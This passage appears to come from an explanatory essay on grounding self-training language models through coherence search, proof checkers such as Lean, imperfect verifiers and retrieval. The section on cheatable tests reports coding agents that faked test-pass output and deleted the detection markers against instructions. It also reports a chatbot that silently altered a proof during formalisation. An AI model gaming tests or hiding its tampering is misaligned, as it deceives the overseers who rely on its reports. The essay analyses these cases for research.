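The most coherent set of answers may not include the most probable individual answers. Suppose the bridge model is asked for both the opening year and the year work began. Its 40% for a 1932 opening is split among starts in 1929 (13%), 1930 (14%) and 1931 (13%), while 30 points of its 35% for 1934 are on a start in 1933. If no other pair is as probable, 1933 and 1934 are the most coherent combination, with χ = log₂ 0.30 = −1.7, compared with −2.8 for the best pair that includes 1932. A search for coherence would then correct the error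 that a majority vote would reinforce. But if the training text had contained a single detailed, false account of a 1932 opening, the same search would have confirmed the error.

Qiu and colleagues explain the benefit as regularization, which means penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't simply memorise its examples. The number −χ is roughly how many bits it takes to describe the answers with a code based on the model's probabilities, so coherent answers have short descriptions. Suppose someone checks N randomly chosen answers against the truth. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by at most

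√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the difference is at most 11 percentage points for answers that take 10 bits to describe, and 32 points for answers that take 100. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, for penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model closest to the process that produces the true answers. They argue that in practice this is a pretrained model. They stress that the result concerns a lower bound on accuracy, and that they haven't tested coherence against other kinds of regularization.

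The theorem alone doesn't explain success without labels, because the bound becomes infinite when N is zero. To explain that success, Qiu and colleagues treat the pretraining data as the labelled examples. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone then has about the same effect as fitting those examples with a penalty for complexity, but they offer only a heuristic argument.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues give the idea some support. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately misleading ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities. But when they measured how much more probable the solutions became when the judge read them together, the honest ones scored higher. The false arguments apparently fitted together less well, and the measure picked this up even though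 the judge couldn't follow the mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the misleading solutions on request, so the measure may not work as well on a model that has learned to deceive.

### Whether the method is closed

After pretraining, the model produces both the labels and the judgments on them. By the data-processing inequality, the labels can't contain more information about the world than was already in the model, the claims and the rules. Qiu and colleagues accept this. They call the search for coherence unsupervised but the whole process, including pretraining on human text, semi-supervised. ICM is therefore close to a closed loop unless we count pretraining as part of it, which makes it an open one.

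People also choose the claims, word the task and write the consistency rule, and the rule can introduce true labels without anyone noticing. Shrivastava and colleagues report that this happened with TruthfulQA. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if and only if their true labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same true label, so ICM had to mark them all True or all False. Since they can't all be the biggest, the rule nearly revealed that they were all False. The near-perfect result on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can do without labels. The rules for the other three tasks didn't use the true labels.

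The basic version of ICM also keeps the pretrained model fixed while it searches. This can keep the system consistent with what the model learned in pretraining, but it can't correct anything the model learned wrongly. Qiu and colleagues likewise recommend starting each round of training afresh, to avoid model collapse.

A model's answers can become more consistent and less useful, even when the model itself doesn't change. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the model rewrote its answers in light of the others. The emotional answers kept their style, but the scientific ones drifted towards it, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose the setting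 where this effect was clearest. In a separate test on school mathematics, they limited such collapse by giving each new answer an even chance of coming from the original prompt instead of the current one, and a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy still rose from 25% to 36%.

### Preferences a model cannot guess

Wen and colleagues designed one test for ICM to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better without being told about this preference, and ICM did no better than random guessing. Nothing in the poems or in the model's general idea of poetic quality indicates what this one person happens to prefer, but the person could have stated it in a single sentence.

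Widely shared values are easier to recover. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments and compared its labels with human annotators' labels. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on everyday morality rose from 65% to 86%. On utilitarian questions, where the model picks the more pleasant of two experiences, it rose only from 52% to 60%.

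The annotators for these questions were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset's creators discarded cases on which the annotators disagreed too much. High accuracy therefore shows that the model can reproduce common moral views from its training text, not that those views are right or that the model could represent people who reject them. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

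### Tests with less convenient data

On the standard tests, truth was usually the most noticeable difference between the claims, about half the claims were true, and every claim had a definite answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested several probes, which read a truth score from a model's internal activity, and the method of feeding a model's predictions back as examples, which takes less compute than ICM. They did not run ICM itself.

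The first test added a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem after reading that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and using a different grammatical tense changed most by less than 2.

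The problem was worse with political statements. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that were coherent but matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

The effects of unbalanced data were harmful but varied more. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Guessing gives 50%. No method that relied only on unlabelled data exceeded 75%. A probe trained on true labels for a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with a smaller one. On mathematics, some label-free probes did as well or better when all their training solutions were wrong, but much worse when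 all were right.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that are neither objectively true nor false, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the political claims scores near the middle and reserve extreme scores for the mathematics. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics scores. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim alike, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle. None of the methods they tested reached 60%, even though some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time.

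Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easy task, helped only partly. The tests left out fine-tuning, and some of the mixtures were artificial. But they undermine the case for internal checking on tasks that people can't judge, where it matters most, because nobody has the labels that would reveal that a model has settled on the wrong concept.

### Coherentism and the isolation objection

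Philosophers have long debated whether coherence can justify human beliefs. A person who claims to know something needs reasons, which seem to need further reasons, and so on without end. Foundationalists stop this regress at beliefs that don't depend on other beliefs for all their support, such as those that come from perception. Coherentists hold that a whole system of beliefs is justified because its members support one another, so justification doesn't have to run in a line from one belief to the next.

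*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003, revised 2025), gives the example of three beliefs about a man named John: he was at the scene of a robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None follows logically from the other two, but each makes the others more likely. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis called such a set "congruent", meaning that each member is more probable given the rest. ICM's mutual predictability is very similar, except that it measures how probable each label is given the others, not how much the others raise its probability.

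According to the isolation objection, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it gives no reason to think that any of them match the world. The alternative-systems objection is that many coherent systems contradict one another. A novelist could write one consistent history in which the bridge opened in 1932 and another in which it opened in 1934. If coherence were enough to justify a belief, a person would be justified in believing either history.

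Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Lewis called them "supposed facts asserted", Nicholas Rescher "truth-candidates", and Laurence BonJour "cognitively spontaneous beliefs", which arise without deliberate inference. Coherence then applies to beliefs that already have some connection with the world. If a theory requires these beliefs to have some credibility of their own, philosophers call it weak foundationalism. BonJour instead argued that coherence could justify beliefs with no initial credibility.

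Qiu and colleagues give much the same reply to the worry that a model may settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model has learned from so much text that most falsehoods conflict with something in that text. They concede that this works only if the truth is more coherent, by the model's own measure, than its average set of answers. Otherwise, the search may end in a coherent falsehood.

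### When agreement indicates truth

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who tries to check a remembered departure time by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a report in it is true. The copies would agree even if the report were false.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, supply a formula that makes the difference precise. Several independent sources each report one claim. Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. If a₀ is the prior probability that all the claims are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on, then after the reports all the claims are true with probability

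a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …).

Suppose the prior probability of 1934 is 35%, and a newspaper with x = 0.1 gives that year. The probability rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1), or 84%. If a second, independent newspaper agrees, the last term becomes 0.65 × 0.01 and the probability rises to 98%. A second copy of the first newspaper leaves it at 84%, because sources that act in unison count as one. If x is 1, so that each source is as likely to report a falsehood as a truth, any number of agreeing sources leaves the probability at 35%, which is a serious problem for BonJour's hope of building justification from sources that have no credibility individually.

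Bovens and Hartmann used the formula to ask whether more coherent information is always more credible, all else being equal. The two sets of three claims in the table have the same prior probability of being entirely true.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Probability after reports, x = 0.1 | Probability after reports, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
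| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Set B is more credible when the sources are good, and set A when they are mediocre. So whichever set we call more coherent will be less credible than the other for some sources. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no coherence ranking of all sets can always track credibility if it depends only on the probabilities of the claims. Olsson reached a similar conclusion through a logically unrelated proof.

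Coherentists can respond in several ways. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suggest giving up the assumption that any two sets can be compared. *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* (Schupbach, 2007) argues that the result depends on which factors are held equal, and that other plausible choices avoid it. Neither proof makes agreement worthless, since two independent newspapers are still better than one. But both sides can accept that agreement is good evidence only when the sources are somewhat reliable and somewhat independent.

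A language model's judgments only partly meet these conditions. They all come from the same weights, so in that respect they resemble copies of one newspaper. But the model may have learned from an engineer's report when work on the bridge began, and from a mayor's diary when it opened. If those facts agree, their agreement reflects two independent sources, and a search for coherence can use it. But the model's judgments will agree just as well if every page about the bridge copied one mistaken guidebook. Neither the coherence score nor the model's confidence distinguishes these cases.

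### Coherence among values

Coherence is a more plausible standard for judgments about values than for judgments about facts such as dates. In the method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people revise their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. If there are no moral facts beyond what people would accept after such reflection, the isolation objection is much weaker. But people who start with different judgments may reach different equilibria, so the alternative-systems objection remains.

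Qiu and colleagues present their theory as a formal version of this process. They write that people came to see slavery as wrong partly because it was inconsistent with innate human rights. Yet a defender of slavery could have removed the inconsistency by denying that everyone has such rights. Coherence requires giving up one belief or the other, and the choice depends on which one people hold more firmly.

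## Proof checkers, program tests and game rules

When two of a system's judgments conflict, coherence alone can't determine which one to give up, but in chess, mathematics and much of programming, a fixed mechanical procedure can. The rules of chess determine who has won, a proof assistant checks every step of a proof, and running a program shows what it does. A system with access to such a procedure can improve using data it generates almost entirely by itself.

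### Why filtered guesses can teach a model something

Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some theorem in 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of writing at least one. If a proof assistant rejects the failures, the model can train on only the correct proofs. It may then succeed more often on related theorems, including some it could hardly ever prove before, and those proofs become training data for the next round. If the model trained on all 500 attempts instead, it would at best keep succeeding 1% of the time.

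The method works even if the model is very unreliable. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the proof assistant Lean as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel gives a proof the same verdict whether a mathematician, a language model or a random-number generator wrote it. A bad model wastes computing time, but its mistakes don't become accepted theorems.

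### From board games to mathematics and code

Game-playing programs used this principle long before language models did. The best-known is DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the result. A search then explores likely continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network's first choice. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. The result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

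(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the legal moves and π is the share of the search that went to each.

The first term corrects the network's forecasts against real results. The second trains the network to pick immediately the moves that the search took longer to find. Suppose the network overrates a certain kind of attack. The search relies on the network's forecasts, so it will tend to favour the attack too, and without the game result z, each could keep reinforcing the other's error. But if the attack is bad, the program loses games with it, and training lowers the forecast.

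DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the same approach to mathematics, with Lean in place of the rules of the game. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), DeepMind converted about 80 million mathematical statements into formal code and trained AlphaProof on them by reinforcement learning. When a problem is hard, AlphaProof first generates millions of similar ones and learns from them. DeepMind's entry in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, of which AlphaProof was the main part, solved four of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved.

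Some of the 80 million statements may have been mistranslated from the originals. That does little harm in training, because Lean still correctly checks proofs of the statement it receives. Speed is a more practical drawback. The mathematician Sang-il Oum notes that when Lean's library lacks a theorem, AlphaProof has to prove it from scratch, whereas a human mathematician would cite it.

*Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues, 2025) also does without human-written problems. One language model writes short Python programs and then solves puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructing the program from examples. Running the code shows whether each answer is right. The model gets a higher reward for proposing puzzles that it seldom solves, but no reward for those it never solves. A 7-billion-parameter coding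 model trained this way gained about ten percentage points on average across tests of mathematics and programming.

This loop resembles R-Zero, in which one model also writes problems for another. But R-Zero gives the full reward to the most common answer even when it is wrong, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for a wrong answer about a program's output, however common it is. Both systems start with models that have already learned from human text.

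### Whether a checker inside the system is outside

Lean or a Python interpreter can be an anchor even in a system that is closed in Schaul's sense. The checker's location matters only if it lets the learner alter the checker or the record of its results.

He et al. draw the boundary differently. They class a reward as external if it relies on checking being easier than solving, and they include a model's explicit judgments of its own solutions. But unlike the results of a Lean check, those judgments can drift, because retraining the model changes them.

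A fixed checker also brings in no new observations, so Lean can't supply the year a bridge opened.

### Schaul's thought experiment and the proof of 2026

In 2024, Schaul used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, to illustrate how far a closed system might get. In his imagined system, an agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection for lemmas, the smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the first collection. Over time it learns to break theorems into parts and to formulate lemmas that it can reuse. In the example, it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the outside observer stops the system.

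The agent's own statements go into L, so it can't earn points by inventing trivial theorems and proving them. The reward would still need careful design, because if every different proof counted as new, the agent could pad an easy proof with redundant steps and collect points indefinitely. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics isn't typical, because it avoids most of the difficulty of getting reliable feedback.

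Two years later, AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an early attempt in August, by an unreleased version of Claude, improved a bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis but did not prove it. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and Claude did more and more of the work. For example, International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the argument uses a chain of operations known as theta lifts, and that Claude suggested how long to make it.

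Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could read that much, and Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's library of formal mathematics.) IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which describes four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. As *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, people wrote it before the proof existed.
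- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proved.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. Two of them also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, and Gödel's second theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland found no axioms in the proof beyond Lean's three standard ones. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. One checker needed only about three minutes, according to Head Topics'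 *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

The real case matches Schaul's story in its feedback but was less autonomous. Schaul's agent learns alone from its own verified lemmas. Claude had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and Alpöge, who helped choose where to look, describes a search that a person steered. The proof shows that a fixed checker can certify an argument that no person fully understands, but because of this human help, it doesn't show that a closed loop would have found the argument.

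### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A larger experiment needed less human guidance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results came from one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computing each.

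Only some of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, put the share at about 45% of the papers in November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's figure as about 42% of the main results. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors.

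The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. The withdrawals are a small example of how an error can spread when a system builds on its own unchecked results, and a complete Lean proof could not have contained the faulty step.

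Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that Lean has not checked. Mathematicians also want theorems that are worth knowing, and no program can yet check for that. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Only seven seemed relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

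### What an accepted proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what someone meant. For example, it would accept a proof that every bridge that opened both before 1900 and after 1950 is made of glass. No such bridge exists, so the claim is true regardless of what bridges are made of. If a model writes both the statements and the proofs, a training loop that rewards proofs may reward many statements of this kind. The volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's to guard against a mismatch.

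The problem also arises in serious mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists, and described this as part of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem expressly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. His objection would stand even if the Lean code were flawless.

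The written version of a proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

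They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker result. Another bound differs in both its content and its proof. The Lean code still shows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument is sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

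Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This result is about the general problem, so it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation. *Unit* (2026) suggests making such checks easier by giving each notion and each step of the written proof its own named counterpart in the formal one.

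### Tests that an agent can cheat

Program tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a test asks a program to sort three particular lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns them will pass, though it can't sort anything else. An agent with access to the test files could also fake a pass, for example by editing the tests or the report of their results.

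The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and evaluates each new version on programming tasks. Some agents wrote fake testing-tool output that showed every test passing, although they had never run the tests. The researchers then asked the system to reduce these fabrications, which their scoring program detected using special markers in the agent's logs. One version removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and received a perfect score. A log that the agent can write is part of the agent's state, so it can't serve as an outside source of truth.

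Even occasional cheating can matter if a developer trains on every solution that passes the tests. Suppose an agent solves 10% of a set of hard tasks honestly and passes the tests on another 4% by cheating. Cheating then accounts for 29% of the accepted solutions, and training on them makes cheating more likely in the next round.

### Training with an imperfect verifier

The same arithmetic applies to any verifier that makes mistakes. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted outputs that are right is

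pt / (pt + (1 − p) f).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all outputs are correct, 99% of the accepted ones are correct. That share falls to 50% when one output in a hundred is correct, and to 9% when one in a thousand is. So a verifier that works well on easy problems may fill the training set with errors on hard ones.

If the verifier's mistakes are random, repeated rounds of training can overcome them. Each round multiplies the odds of a right output by t/f, which is 100 here. If a model starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a right output and matches the accepted data exactly, its chance rises to 9% after one round and 91% after two. Consistent mistakes are worse because more rounds don't correct them. If a faulty checker accepts both 1932 and 1934 for the bridge and rejects every other year, the ratio of 1932 to 1934 answers will stay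 at 40 to 35 no matter how many rounds the model trains.

Yi and colleagues worked out the long-run effect for linear regression, where a model estimates unknown coefficients θ from data of the form y = xᵀθ + noise. In each round, the model generates data from its current estimate, a verifier filters the data, and the model fits a new estimate to what remains. The verifier accepts a data point if

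|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where θ_c is the verifier's own belief about the coefficients, r measures how lenient it is, and σ_c allows for noise. It answers only yes or no.

For example, suppose the bridge is 500 metres long, the model's estimate is 510, and the verifier's is 503. The model generates measurements that scatter around 510 with a standard deviation of 10, and the verifier accepts those within 10 metres of 503. This removes far more high values than low ones, so the average of the accepted values is below 510. If that average becomes the model's new estimate and the process repeats with plenty of samples, the estimate falls to 505.0, then 503.6, then 503.2, and settles at 503.

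The pull towards 503 also prevents collapse. A chance error in one round shrinks by about 70% in the next, so errors can't build up as they do when a model trains on unfiltered output. But the pull is just as strong on a model that starts out better than its verifier. A model that begins at 501 moves to 502.4 and then 502.8, which almost triples its error. A stricter verifier would bring either model to 503 sooner, but only an unbiased one would bring it to 500.

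Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its digits eventually looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, the output degraded badly. Their theory predicts that such early gains level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

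Sheen and Zhou extended the analysis in October 2026 to an unbiased verifier, which accepts any answer within a distance δ of the truth. When the model retrains all its coefficients, halving δ can cut the squared error inherited from the original model to about a sixteenth, if δ is already small compared with the random variation in the model's answers. If the verifier is strict enough, each round of retraining shrinks the inherited error by a constant factor.

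Making the verifier too strict can hurt, however, because fewer answers pass. When a developer retrains only some of the model's coefficients, a common way to save computing power, making the verifier stricter first lowers the total error and then raises it. If a model's answers hardly vary, a strict verifier mostly keeps examples that the model already handled well, and the model learns little from them. Adding some randomness can therefore help, even though it makes the average answer worse.

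Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, a position paper from June, bound the harm that an imperfect verifier can do. Let V be the distribution of outcomes as the verifier reports them and V* the true distribution. If the reward R always lies between −C and C, the averages of R under V and V* differ by at most 2C times the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(ε/2), where ε is an upper limit on KL(V‖V*). Therefore

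true reward ≥ measured reward − C√(2ε).

With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, a measured reward of 0.9 guarantees a true reward of at least 0.7. A developer has to reduce ε to a quarter of its value to halve the possible loss.

The bound applies only if ε stays small for the model's outputs after training. A developer might measure a tiny ε on ordinary solutions, but training favours outputs that the verifier overrates, so the verifier may misjudge many more of the later outputs. Once ε reaches 2, the bound guarantees nothing. Reward models trained on human preferences are especially prone to this problem.

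### Where no mechanical checker exists

Most tasks people give language models have no checker equivalent to Lean. Yi and colleagues give image quality and open-ended writing as examples where a single score is subjective. Schaul observes that well-grounded measures of language usually cover only narrow tasks, while general-purpose feedback from AI can be exploited.

Schaul proposes combining many narrow tasks as "language games", each with rules and a scoring function that a programmer can write in code. An agent might practise negotiation in one and debate in another. No game has to perfectly match what people want, as long as an overall judge can tell which games do more good than harm, if necessary after the agent has played them. This makes the judge's task easier, but the judge must still be right about what people want.

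In commerce and science, real-world outcomes can also serve as checks. Ding and Wang point out that whether a payment clears or a parcel arrives does not depend on what the model predicted. They argue that such outcomes make better training signals than simulations, whose designers can include only the situations they anticipate. But physical results arrive slowly, and many good decisions turn out badly by chance.

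For ordinary facts, a program can often rule out an answer without being able to confirm one. It can reject 30 February 1934 as a bridge's opening date, or any date before construction began. But 1932 and 1934 may both pass every such test, and then someone has to consult a record.

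## Retrieval and verified databases

Software can look up facts for a language model, such as whether a bridge opened in 1932 or 1934. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for material on each question and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. The collection is an outside source as long as its contents don't depend on the model.

### From a question to a cited answer

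The method got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system, and most later ones, work roughly as follows:

1. The program turns the question x into a query. Lewis and colleagues used a neural network that converts the question into a list of numbers, q(x).
2. It searches the collection. Another network has already converted each document z into a list of numbers, d(z). The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score when question and document match.
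3. It ranks the documents. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p(z|x), and the program keeps the top few.
4. It inserts the text of these documents into the prompt, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer. Current chatbots often add a citation, usually a link to the page.

Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, then searched them and kept the top five or ten. Newer "deep research" agents search the web instead, and may run a hundred or more searches before writing a report.

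### Summing over documents

The system by Lewis and colleagues has the model answer once for each document and then combines the answers:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z), with the sum running over the documents z that the program kept.

Here p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model gives to answer y when it has read document z. Suppose a search about the bridge finds three documents, with these probabilities:

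| Document | Weight from the search | Probability of 1932 | Probability of 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's record, which gives 1934 | 50% | 3% | 95% |
| A tourist office's page, which gives 1932 | 30% | 93% | 5% |
| A page about the bridge with no date | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| All three combined | 100% | 37% | 56% |

The probability of 1934 is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 56%, compared with 35% without a search. For the page with no date, the model relies on its memory. If the search had given the tourist office 50% and the city's record 30%, the result would be 55% for 1932 and 38% for 1934. The search would still return the right document, but the model would usually give the wrong year.

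Many later systems put all the documents into one prompt and have the model answer once. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) traces this practice to 2021. The model can then compare documents, and might detect that the tourist office gives no source for its date. But each document's weight now depends on how the model processes the prompt instead of being fixed by the search scores. *BERAG* (2026) returns to conditioning on one document at a time and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

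### A correction for one answer

Retrieval changes the prompt but not the model's weights. If someone asks about the bridge the next day and the program doesn't search, the model again gives 1932 a probability of 40%. It may also get the bridge's age wrong, because that question needs its own search.

Replacing the document collection that a system retrieves from can update its answers without further training, though the answers are only as current as the collection. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, it was right only 12% of the time in one pairing and 4% in the other.

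A loop that uses retrieval without training doesn't change the model's weights, so they can't drift or improve. If a developer trains the model on answers it gave with the city's record in its prompt, the date does enter the weights. The record then serves as the outside distribution in the mixing formulas.

### Databases that people have checked

A search of the open web may return pages of any quality. One alternative is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in a fixed form, such as (the bridge, year of opening, 1934). A program can look up the value directly, so the model doesn't have to extract it from a page.

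Google's Data Commons combines such graphs for public statistics and holds more than 250 billion data points. National census bureaus, health ministries and bodies such as the United Nations collect the figures and are accountable for them. The Data Commons team finds the assumptions behind the data and converts the data to a common format. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DataGemma, a set of models that consult Data Commons.

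In one version of DataGemma, the model writes a question next to each statistic it produces. Software sends the question to the Data Commons database and shows the user both figures. With the larger of two models, the figures the database returned were accurate 59% of the time, compared with 17% for the model's own. When a database figure was wrong, it was usually because the lookup software had returned a related statistic instead of the right one.

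In another version, the software retrieves whole tables and gives them to a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. About 99% of the numbers in its answers were accurate, compared with 39% of the few numbers it gave without the tables. But the evaluators checked the numbers against the tables, so they would not have noticed an error in a table. About a quarter of the conclusions the model drew from the numbers were wrong or went beyond the data. For example, it concluded from a median age of 35 that there were many young professionals and families.

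The main weakness was coverage. Only 24% to 29% of the 101 test questions received an answer with figures from the database. For the rest, the usual reason was that the model generated the wrong database queries or that Data Commons had no relevant data. Data Commons holds over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States, far fewer for other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and fewer still for the rest of the world. Official statistics also cannot answer questions about things that no statistical office has measured.

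Collections of fact-checks cover a different kind of claim. Journalists at organisations such as Full Fact in Britain investigate one claim at a time, usually after it has begun to spread, so a chatbot may look for a fact-check that doesn't exist yet. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a video clip, probably altered with AI, that falsely accused a Senate candidate. In an early test, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results), Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation. AFP found that after fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the tools cited them. But Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

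### Accuracy with and without search

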